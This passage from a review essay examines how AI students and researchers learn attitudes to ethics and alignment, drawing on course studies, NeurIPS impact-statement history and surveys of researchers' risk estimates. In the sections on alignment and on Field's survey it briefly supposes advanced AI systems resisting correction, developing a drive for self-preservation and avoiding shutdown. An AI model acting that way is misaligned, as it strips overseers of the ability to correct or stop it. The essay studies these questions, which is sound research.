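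So some computing students had met alignment concerns in ethics courses before 2021, and which kind of worry they heard about may have depended on the department that ran the course. Raji and colleagues don't count how many courses assigned each book. A lecturer may also assign *Superintelligence* to criticise it, and students may never open it.

Raji and colleagues object to training engineers as "ethical unicorns", people with a little social awareness who expect to solve social problems alone. Executives and sales staff often make the decisions that lead to harm, sometimes without telling the engineers what the product is for. Raji and colleagues would rather have computing students learn to work with experts from other fields. That is a sensible answer to a course that lists a few principles and leaves students to apply them. But it risks encouraging students to leave ethics to other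 experts, as the master's students did when they left it to "the legal team". A course in collaboration would have to teach students to keep sharing responsibility for a problem after they bring in other experts.

### Why instructors leave ethics out

Smith, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Ethics in Computing Courses*, surveyed 138 people who taught computing in higher education, about nine in ten of them in the United States. Ninety-three per cent agreed that students gain value from discussing ethics in computing classes. Nearly three-quarters disagreed that departments such as philosophy or sociology should teach ethics instead. Yet when asked about a specific course they taught, 42 respondents said they left ethics out of it.

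Of those 42, 60 per cent said no specific barrier stopped them. Some wanted to leave the subject to other courses or to philosophers. Others prioritized technical material, saw no connection with their topic, had no control over the syllabus, lacked time or encouragement, or thought ethics would distract students. One, who taught a mathematical course, wrote, "There are not a lot of ethical issues." Another instructor thought it a disservice to teach anything about algorithms without mentioning algorithmic bias.

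Each of these decisions can be reasonable, but together they can produce a degree in which students hear almost nothing about ethics. One algorithms instructor, who was passionate about ethics, had not thought of any ethical issue that fitted the course, but would certainly have included some in a machine learning course, where the connection was obvious. If the machine learning instructor has too much technical material to cover, students hear about ethics in neither course. They don't see the instructors' reasons, and may well conclude that the department thinks the subject unimportant. Hafferty and colleagues would call this omission part of the null curriculum.

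In the same survey, 93 per cent of the instructors saw value in these discussions for students, but only 61 per cent agreed that their colleagues considered it important to include ethics. This looks like the gap Vaidyanathan described among medical students, though the two questions were worded differently. Smith and colleagues also recruited volunteers through social media and email. People who answer an unpaid survey about teaching ethics probably care more about it than their colleagues do, so the respondents may have judged their colleagues correctly.

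### What accreditation requires

Departments face some outside pressure to teach ethics. Raji and colleagues write that ABET, which accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States, requires an ethics course. Smith and colleagues quote an older version of its computer science requirement, which asks that students have "an understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues and responsibilities". That wording doesn't mention a course, and Smith and colleagues note that departments interpret it in various ways. One department might run a compulsory course on AI and society, while another might add two lectures on copyright and professional conduct to a software project.

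The quoted wording names no particular danger, so a department could leave out bias, privacy or alignment and still satisfy it. The wording therefore gives students little reason to think the profession expects them to know about alignment.

Neither this requirement nor Raji and colleagues' list of courses shows how many AI degrees taught alignment in 2025 or 2026. A count of such courses in current catalogues should record whether they are compulsory. An optional seminar mostly attracts students who already take the subject seriously, so ten new seminars could open without changing what the average graduate knows. One compulsory lecture in an introductory machine learning course would reach every student in it, including those who think alignment is science fiction, and would show them that their department considers it part of the field.

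### What influential papers present as valuable

Doctoral students spend less time on courses and more on reading papers they hope to match. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the 100 most cited papers from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Acceptance at these conferences matters a great deal to a research career, so authors write to persuade reviewers. Birhane and colleagues reasoned that such papers reveal what authors believe their community values. The papers are therefore better evidence of a norm than of the authors' private opinions.

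The researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences, and marked every property a sentence presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, worked through ten papers together until they agreed, and added new values as they found them. Separately, they graded how far each paper connected its project to a need in society and whether it considered possible harm.

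| What Birhane and colleagues found | Papers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Presents performance as valuable | 96 |
| Presents generalization as valuable | 89 |
| Presents efficiency as valuable | 84 |
| Presents novelty as valuable | 77 |
| Mentions any societal need | 32 |
| Gives at least some justification for the link to that need | 15 |
| Mentions any possible harm | 2 |
| Discusses a possible harm | 1 |

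No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team was looking for such principles from the start.

Pairs of annotators worked independently on 40 per cent of the papers as a check. They agreed 87 per cent of the time when marking values in sentences, but much of that could be chance, since most values are absent from most sentences. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck. It was 0.45 for the values in each paper, 0.60 for the grades on societal need and 0.79 for the grades on possible harm. The figure of two papers in 100 is therefore more dependable than the exact shares for each value. Noticing whether a paper mentions harm is also easier than deciding whether a sentence praises efficiency.

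All of these papers appeared before 2020, when NeurIPS first asked authors about the impact of their work, and half date from 2008 and 2009, when few people outside the field used machine learning. The results describe what students in the 2010s found in the papers they admired, which may differ from what students find now. An author's silence also doesn't prove indifference. Someone who worries about surveillance may think an eight-page paper on a faster training method is the wrong place to say so. But a student reading the paper can't see that worry, and if most authors leave their worries out, she may conclude that serious researchers don't have them.

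In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They defined ten values, labelled 1,032 sentences by hand, and built word lists to detect them in the rest. Abstracts in AI-related areas such as computer vision still emphasised performance, generalization and novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as researchers stating their values more clearly.

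The study by Jiang and colleagues isn't a replication of the finding about harm. It covered only abstracts, where authors are least likely to discuss drawbacks, and it doesn't report what share of papers mention harm. It also used a kind of automatic labelling that Birhane and colleagues had tried and rejected. In their test, automatic labelling favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those that authors express more subtly. The word lists used by Jiang and colleagues performed reasonably well against their own hand labels, but someone would need to read a new set of influential papers to find out whether they now discuss harm more often.

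### Benefits that nobody has to prove

In Birhane and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 32 papers that mentioned a societal need did nothing to justify their connection to it. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that the field of machine learning tolerates this. An author can call a facial recognition method convenient or reliable and support the claim only with a score on a standard dataset. If the method later fails in use, nobody revisits the paper. Kou and colleagues mention Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

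Kou and colleagues trace part of the problem to a belief that a machine learning researcher's job is to build models that perform well, not to justify claims about society. Experienced readers know to ignore the sentence about curing disease or helping teachers. Kou and colleagues also suggest that the habit of making grand claims spreads because junior researchers cite senior researchers' older work, including its grand claims.

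A newcomer who copies the structure of admired papers could learn that a claim about benefit is a formality that needs no evidence, and that nobody expects a matching claim about harm. Kou and colleagues make an argument about how the field works. They did not measure how students learn to write introductions, but their argument is consistent with what Birhane and colleagues counted.

### The impact statements of 2020

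In 2020 NeurIPS began to require papers to discuss their potential harms as well as their benefits. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how the rule came about. Two papers at the 2019 conference had drawn angry criticism online. One was about generating a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice, and the other was about predicting whether an image came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication. The organisers of the next conference took up a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, who thought it irresponsible for computing papers to promote the benefits of the work and leave out its risks.

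Every author now had to add a statement on broader impact, though those submitting theoretical work could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could also send a paper to specialists for ethics review. About 90 per cent of papers included a substantive statement, averaging seven sentences. Many researchers resented the task. Shevlane quotes one who said in a 2020 survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels."

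An academic who worked on algorithms for neural networks told Shevlane that the statements were poor because authors want their papers accepted and so avoid anything that might annoy a reviewer. They wrote that a better algorithm might reduce carbon emissions, because the topic was safe and seemed to be what people expected. Several interviewees also suspected that lawyers and publicity staff checked company researchers' statements.

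Authors had little reason to fear rejection on ethical grounds. In 2020, thirteen papers went to ethics review and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 it recruited 105 ethics reviewers, rejected one paper on ethical grounds and accepted eight on condition that the authors revised them. It rejected nearly 7,000 for academic reasons. The 2021 organisers said they wanted to educate authors, not police them, so they intended the rejection rate to be low. Still, a student with a month before the deadline would have been wise to spend it on her experiments rather than on ethics.

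Shevlane read the ethics reviews of 14 papers from 2021 and found that authors could usually satisfy reviewers by changing the text. One paper presented a way to identify people from how they play chess, and implied that the method would work on other behaviour, such as writing. After the organisers asked for more discussion, the authors added a section saying that researchers should first study identification in harmless settings like chess, to understand its risks. A reviewer of another paper, on text generation, criticised its general optimism and called the problem "extremely complex". The authors copied that phrase into their text, and the conference accepted both papers.

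These authors may still have learned something from having to read a specialist's criticism, and perhaps they chose their next project differently. Shevlane did not try to measure this. The exchanges do show that authors could pass ethics review by learning how to write about risk, whatever they thought about it.

### An alignment concern that an author deleted

For alignment, the most telling case comes from another conference, ICLR. In the ethics statement of a reinforcement learning paper submitted for 2022, the authors wrote that their problem was relevant to building artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and expressed concern that such a system "might go out of human control in the future". One reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked for a revision that addressed the paper's specific implications. The authors removed the concern.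 In the new version, they wrote that they could not foresee any negative social impact and that, since they had tested the algorithm on simulated robots, it raised no concerns about discrimination or bias.

The reviewer had a point, because no single paper on training robots is likely to decide whether people keep control of AI. Shevlane's explanation is that conferences judge papers one at a time, while the most serious risks come from thousands of papers together. An organiser of NeurIPS 2020 gave a similar reason for exempting theoretical work, saying that authors would end up in "long range, existential risk sort of speculation". On this view, the format discouraged alignment concerns without anyone intending it to.

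A junior author might take away a simpler lesson, that reviewers object to mentions of loss of control but not to mentions of bias, even a statement that there is none. This is one case, and other reviewers may have welcomed such statements. It is valuable because the drafts and the reviewer's comment are public, so readers can see what the authors changed just after the comment.

NeurIPS sent a message on a larger scale in 2020, when it gave a Best Paper award to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that many people regarded as the biggest advance in AI capabilities for years. OpenAI had delayed releasing the paper partly because it feared speeding up progress in capabilities without a matching gain in safety. Rejecting the paper because the model was too powerful would have been hard to reconcile with the conference's purpose. When Shevlane asked, an AI safety researcher agreed that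 the most dangerous papers are roughly the ones that win the citations and awards.

### The rules in 2026

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its separate impact statement with a checklist question. NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist, and its handbook says authors should consider possible negative impacts but need no section on them. The conference rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them.

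*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a paper on whether AI models learn people's deeper values or only their surface preferences, includes the checklist at the end. One question on it is whether the authors discuss both positive and negative impacts on society. The guidance lists disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions, and privacy and security problems as examples of harm. It adds that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application, but that authors should point out a harmful use if there is a direct path to one.

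Two papers from 2026 show how much answers can differ, though not which kind is more common. *TGRL*, on training language models by reinforcement learning, answered yes and explained only that the paper "discusses societal impacts of the proposed method". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* called its own impact negligible but said that its wider line of research had clear potential for harm, which it described in an appendix. This second answer avoids the difficulty that Shevlane identified, since it admits that a small contribution can belong to a risky programme.

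A completed checklist doesn't show who filled it in or whether the answers are true. Trainees may fill in many checklists, since the first author of an AI paper is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, but a supervisor could do it instead, or could tell the student to copy last year's answers. Authors under a deadline also have reasons to tick "yes" whatever they did. To find out what the checklist teaches, a researcher would have to ask students whether they wrote the answers themselves, whether anyone discussed the answers with them, and whether the checklist ever changed what they did.

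The conference also has a code of ethics, which lists eight areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias. Loss of human control is not on the list. Someone who already worries about alignment could fit it under safety, which covers foreseeable harm from a technology's side effects as well as its misuse, or under security, which includes serious accidents. But a student who has never heard of alignment could read the whole list without learning about it.

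In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) says that only the main review process decides whether to accept a paper. Ethics reviewers advise, and the conference rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. It doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects people from unfair suspicion, but it also means that a first-year student reading the accepted papers can't tell which ones raised concerns, or what had to change, unless the authors published the reviews.

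FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, tells authors that if anyone raises ethical concerns about a submission, the organisers will consider its ethical soundness just as they consider its methods. A doctoral student who publishes there may see ethics as part of good research, while one who publishes at NeurIPS may see it as a form to complete. The conferences may not cause this difference, since students who care about ethics are more likely to submit to FAccT.

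### Whether the word "safety" puts researchers off

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that much recent discussion equates AI safety with preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They warn that researchers who want to make AI safe for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the field deals only with extreme scenarios, and people who doubt those scenarios may resist safety measures altogether.

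To show that AI safety covers more than existential risk, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers. When they sorted these by the risk each addressed, the largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. Other large groups covered the difficulty of monitoring opaque models and the mistakes developers make when they specify what a system should do. Only some papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues the tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation.

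The range of safety research in the review depends partly on how its authors searched. A paper could enter the initial results if its title, abstract or keywords contained a form of "robust", even if it never used the word "safety", but they kept only papers whose motivation included a clear need for safe AI. They excluded discussions on online forums such as LessWrong and most work that had not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that this leaves out a significant part of the field. Much writing about alignment appears in those places. The review shows that a great deal of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show how much of the whole field is about extinction.

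The 383 papers cannot show that talk of extinction drives researchers away, because people who stayed away wrote none of them. The claim is plausible, since a student who saw how colleagues treated Krueger at conferences might avoid the word "safety" even if she wanted to make medical software more reliable. But talk of extinction may also attract students who choose the field because they think the stakes are so high. Publications alone cannot show which effect is larger.

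People can accept most of this and still want alignment treated separately. A classifier that misreads a blurred photograph doesn't resist correction, so engineers can test it, find the fault and repair it. Gates's second argument implies that a capable system might resist the repair. If that argument is right, methods from aviation would help less than Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest, since an aircraft doesn't change its behavior when it is inspected. Otherwise, alignment may turn out to be another reliability problem.

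Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to play down existential risk, and their review includes research on corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction). They put corrigibility research under "undesirable behaviour", which had the fewest papers of their eight categories. Work on matching a system's goals to human preferences falls into a different category, "lack of control enforcement", so their totals don't show how much research concerned alignment.

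The broad definition of safety appeals to newcomers because they can call their work on mislabelled data "safety", find colleagues who respect it, and avoid having to defend a prediction about the end of the world. It could also give them the impression that somebody nearby is working on alignment. A department might list ten safety projects on its website, none of which tests whether a model accepts correction.

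## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about risk

Researchers who fear that people will lose control of AI may have little reason to say so in a paper, so several teams have emailed people who work on AI to ask what they think. These surveys reach far more people than interviews can, but in nearly all of them each person answered only once. The main ones date from 2022 to early 2025, before AI's rapid progress in 2026.

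### The one thing that worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked respondents for their single greatest worry. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive since 2020, and collected answers from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3 per cent of those emailed. Among these 4,260 respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and 71 per cent had doctorates.

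In the survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6 per cent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and 4.0 per cent named alignment and control.

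O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3 per cent as a corrective to public debate about extinction. But alignment concerns are broader than extinction, and the team split them across several categories. It counted an answer about the "disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment (1.0 per cent) and one saying "we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety (1.6 per cent). With existential risk and alignment added, these categories total 10 per cent. The true share is probably lower, because one answer can count in several categories and some of the safety answers may concern other dangers. So between 4 and 10 per cent of respondents worried most about something close to losing control of AI.

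Nearly a quarter named malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical use. In these answers, the danger comes from what other people do with AI after it leaves the laboratory. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (2025), Karanam, the survey's main coder, recalls reading thousands of the answers and reports that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its uses. The master's students who left ethics to the legal team had divided responsibility in a similar way.

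Yet two-thirds of the same respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues. Respondents may have taken "the people who create AI systems" to mean a company selling a product and not themselves. Two years earlier, Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, had asked AI researchers in the United States whether they agreed with a more personal statement, that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. The average answer was 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly on the side of disagreement.

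### Universities and firms

Researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 per cent against 7) as their main worry. About 2 per cent of university researchers named damage to the environment, and almost no researchers in firms did. These differences could arise because firms shape their staff's views or because people with different views choose to work in firms.

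According to Karanam, about 3 per cent of respondents at both kinds of employer named existential risk. If one kind strongly encouraged or discouraged that worry, the percentages should differ. But only about 126 people in the whole survey named it, so the team could easily have missed a modest difference.

Answers differed more between respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 51 per cent of the total, and those who did not. About 5 per cent of the first group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of the second. The second group was much more likely to name hype (10 per cent against 2 per cent). A trainee's attitude to alignment may therefore depend more on what her colleagues tell her AI will be able to do than on what she learns about ethics.

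### A five per cent chance of catastrophe

Katja Grace leads a series of surveys at AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 round. Grace's team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They offered 50 dollars for taking part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In total, 2,778 people, or 15 per cent of those invited, took part.

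In one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of "extremely bad". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent, so at least half of respondents gave it 5 per cent or more. Each respondent also answered a more direct question, chosen at random from three.

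| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances causing human extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

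The question about inability to control AI comes closest to alignment, and it has the highest median. This is inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. But the medians exaggerate the gap. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once half of them choose 10 or more. Different people answered the two questions, and the difference between 47 and 51 per cent choosing 10 or more could be chance. Naming a cause may also have made the danger easier to imagine.

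### Why the two results are compatible

A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90 per cent chance that fake videos will distort elections may well name fake videos as her greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues would count her among the 97 per cent who did not name existential risk, while Grace and colleagues would count her among the half who gave it a chance of 5 per cent or more. If every researcher shared her views, none would name extinction as their greatest worry, even though they would all give it a 5 per cent chance.

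Answers to another question in Grace and colleagues' survey support this reading. Of the 1,345 respondents who rated 11 scenarios, 86 per cent said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73 per cent said the same of dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the number of respondents who called it an extreme concern. These researchers put misinformation ahead of alignment, much as O'Donovan's respondents did when they answered without a list of scenarios.

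The 3 per cent therefore doesn't show that other researchers are unconcerned about existential risk, although Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", implies that they are. Nor does a probability of 5 per cent show that anyone is worried, since a respondent may give the figure just to complete a questionnaire and never think about it again. Only about a tenth of Grace and colleagues' respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

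They also asked respondents about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a highly advanced system would follow people's instructions literally and so miss what they meant. Fifty-four per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. A majority thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now. Many researchers in Gates's interviews also accepted an argument about alignment but did not want to work on alignment themselves.

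One survey item comes closer to measuring a norm. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks result from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent of 671 respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A student who shares such a concern might reasonably expect many senior colleagues to think she has misunderstood the research. But the question didn't specify whose concerns, so respondents may have been thinking of the general public.

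### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), he objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to analyse each risk carefully instead of asking how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction.

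Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods (2025), she added that people had often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about existential risk. That would be reassuring if true, but the survey answers show that it is false, even if the exact probabilities make poor forecasts.

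Dietterich is right about the assumption in the question on long-run outcomes, but the three direct questions about extinction don't contain it, and their medians were the same or higher. His wider complaint about framing is harder to dismiss. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. Grace doubts that framing explains the survey result, because someone who means one in a million has little reason to write 5 per cent instead of 0 or 1.

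The framing of the survey questions also matters for studying how trainees learn norms. A newcomer to a research group mostly hears the worries that its members raise without prompting. O'Donovan and colleagues' open question probably gives a better idea of those worries, while Grace and colleagues' questions show what the same members might concede if the newcomer asked them directly.

Dietterich's refusal also illustrates a possible bias, because sceptics who decline can't lower the average. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence that the figure didn't result from worried people flooding the survey, but it doesn't show how the sceptics who declined would have answered.

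Fifty-eight per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent, but sceptics may have been less likely to respond. Suppose that a tenth of non-respondents stayed away out of scepticism and would have given a lower chance, and that the rest resembled the respondents. By a rough calculation, about 53 per cent of everyone invited would then still give at least 5 per cent. The majority would disappear if sceptics made up more than about one in six non-respondents. AI Impacts thinks that even a tenth is unlikely, but it takes that figure from an informal poll of 12 people who declined the 2024 survey, two of whom objected to the likely effects of such research. Two in 12 is one in six, about the share at which the majority would disappear, so the result is less secure than AI Impacts suggests.

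AI Impacts in turn makes a fair criticism of O'Donovan and colleagues, who had a much lower response rate, offered no payment, and excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires from their analysis.

### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Field (2025) investigated the causes of the disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, which Field had drawn from objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, and then read a short article as part of an experiment.

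The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

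Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, because a researcher's own opinion can differ from the norm she supports. She can privately think a danger is exaggerated and still believe that a responsible member of the field should take it seriously.

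Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

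The evidence for that is weak. The correlation between this pair of answers was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, though Field describes the correlation as strong. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 per cent of people who knew this term well agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

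Some of that contrast comes from the sample's few safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in one fellowship in Cambridge, where Field did the study. People presumably apply for such a fellowship because they are already concerned, and they learn its vocabulary once they arrive. Field's average ratings for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average on the "turn off" statement was so low that none can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term well, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20. The comparison would then depend on fewer than 20 people who knew the term, and the remaining gap could be chance.

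Even a strong correlation between knowing alignment terms and worrying about AI wouldn't show which came first. A student who becomes worried about AI may read about alignment and pick up the terms, while one who finds the worry silly has no reason to. People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

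The larger AI Impacts survey also suggests that unfamiliarity with the subject explains only a little of why some researchers are less worried than others. Respondents who had thought a lot about it gave somewhat higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, but those who had barely thought about it still gave a median of 5 per cent. In Gates's interviews, knowing the term "AI alignment" made only a small difference to whether researchers accepted the argument for it.

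### Scientists who expect both harm and benefit

Bao surveyed authors of AI papers at American institutions in March and April 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Of the 29,655 people contacted, 2,352 took part. They rated the likelihood of benefits such as better health and of risks such as job losses, inequality and threats to personal liberty. The risks covered only harm from the way people use AI, not loss of control over it.

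The largest group, 41 per cent, expected both high risks and high benefits. Another 23 per cent expected mainly benefits, and 21 per cent mainly risks. In a 2025 article based on the same survey, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard grouped the answers with a different statistical method. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, the ambivalent group was again 41 per cent, nearly twice its share among the public, but the sceptical group shrank to 9.5 per cent. The finding that many AI scientists are ambivalent therefore looks dependable, while the number of sceptics depends on how the analyst defines the groups.

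Grace and colleagues found a similar mixture of optimism and concern. Sixty-eight per cent of their respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. A trainee can easily mistake colleagues' enthusiasm for a belief that nothing will go wrong.

Of the characteristics Bao measured, attention to political news was most strongly associated with perceived risk. Social liberals also saw more risk than conservatives. Together, all the characteristics, including research field, explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk, so some of what AI researchers think about risk may come from sources outside the control of laboratories and courses. Contrary to Bao's expectation, researchers who had worked with people from more disciplines saw slightly less risk. Raji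 and colleagues propose teaching computing students to collaborate with other fields. This may still be worthwhile, but Bao's result gives little reason to expect that collaboration alone will make students more concerned about risk.

### Technology students

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people between November 2024 and February 2025, most of them graduate students at one private American university. They rated their concern about 12 named risks on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated the risk in ten descriptions of AI products that did not name the danger.

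The students worried more about risks that were named than about the same risks in examples of AI products. Privacy and data security scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its user's habits scored 3.14. The score for social inequality fell from 3.55 to 2.43 when the students considered a learning platform that adapts to each pupil. Yu and colleagues conclude that students who recognise a risk by name often fail to notice it in practice.

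The students may have failed to recognize the risks, which would matter at work, where nobody labels the risks in a new product. But they may also have judged the products correctly. A smart-home assistant is a fairly mild threat to privacy compared with what the words "privacy" and "data security" can bring to mind, such as a stolen medical record. To test whether students fail to recognize risks, the researchers would need products that experts agree are dangerous.

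Computer science students averaged about 4.0 across the named risks, compared with about 3.1 for students of other subjects. This is evidence against the idea that technical training makes students indifferent to harm, at least when somebody names the harm for them. Computer science and data science students were also more willing to adopt the products, and Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence explains this. They also credit technical education with making men and women equally aware of risk. Neither explanation has much support, because they didn't measure anyone before the courses began and the comparison group had only 23 people.

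Alignment was not among the 12 named risks. The closest was autonomous weapons, which are dangerous even when they work as their makers intend.

### Junior and senior researchers

If training changes how people see alignment, researchers at different stages should hold different views. None of these surveys reports doctoral students' views of alignment separately from professors'. The closest evidence is from Grace and colleagues, who found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Scientific American that junior people were probably more likely to respond. Even if she is right, an excess of juniors shouldn't distort the result much, because juniors and seniors gave similar answers.

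Bao found that older scientists saw slightly less risk from AI, with a difference of about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale between two people 30 years apart in age. The finding concerned everyday harms, and the older scientists had trained in a different period, so it doesn't show how a career in AI affects a person's views on risk.

Selection also complicates any comparison between stages. Suppose that 100 people start doctorates in AI and 40 of them are concerned about alignment. Nobody changes their mind over the next five years, but 20 of the concerned leave for jobs in AI safety. Of the 80 who remain, 20 are concerned, so the share has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. A cross-sectional survey would make it look as if the training had changed people's minds.

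Different movements of people produce quite different results from the same starting point.

| What happens to the 100 entrants | Concerned among those who remain |
|---|---|
| 20 concerned people leave for safety work | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| 2 concerned people leave for safety work | 38 of 98 (39%) |
| 20 unconcerned people leave for companies | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| 20 concerned people leave, and 12 of the others become concerned | 32 of 80 (40%) |

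The case in which only two people leave is probably more realistic, since AI Impacts describes the academic AI safety community as quite small. Departures for safety jobs could then explain only a small drop in concern. But people's worries can also lead them to leave AI altogether or never enter it. In Cech's study, first-year students with strong commitments to public welfare were more likely than others to leave engineering.

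The result also depends on whom the researchers contact. A survey of one department would miss the students who had left for safety work, and so would show a fall in average concern about risk. If those students published at the leading conferences, AI Impacts would still email them and would find no fall.

In the last case in the table, concern stays at 40 per cent although 20 people have left and 12 have changed their minds. Grace and colleagues' finding about seniority could hide similar changes. It makes a large overall difference between junior and senior researchers unlikely, but it can't show that training leaves individuals' views unchanged.

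### Whether anyone has asked the same trainees twice

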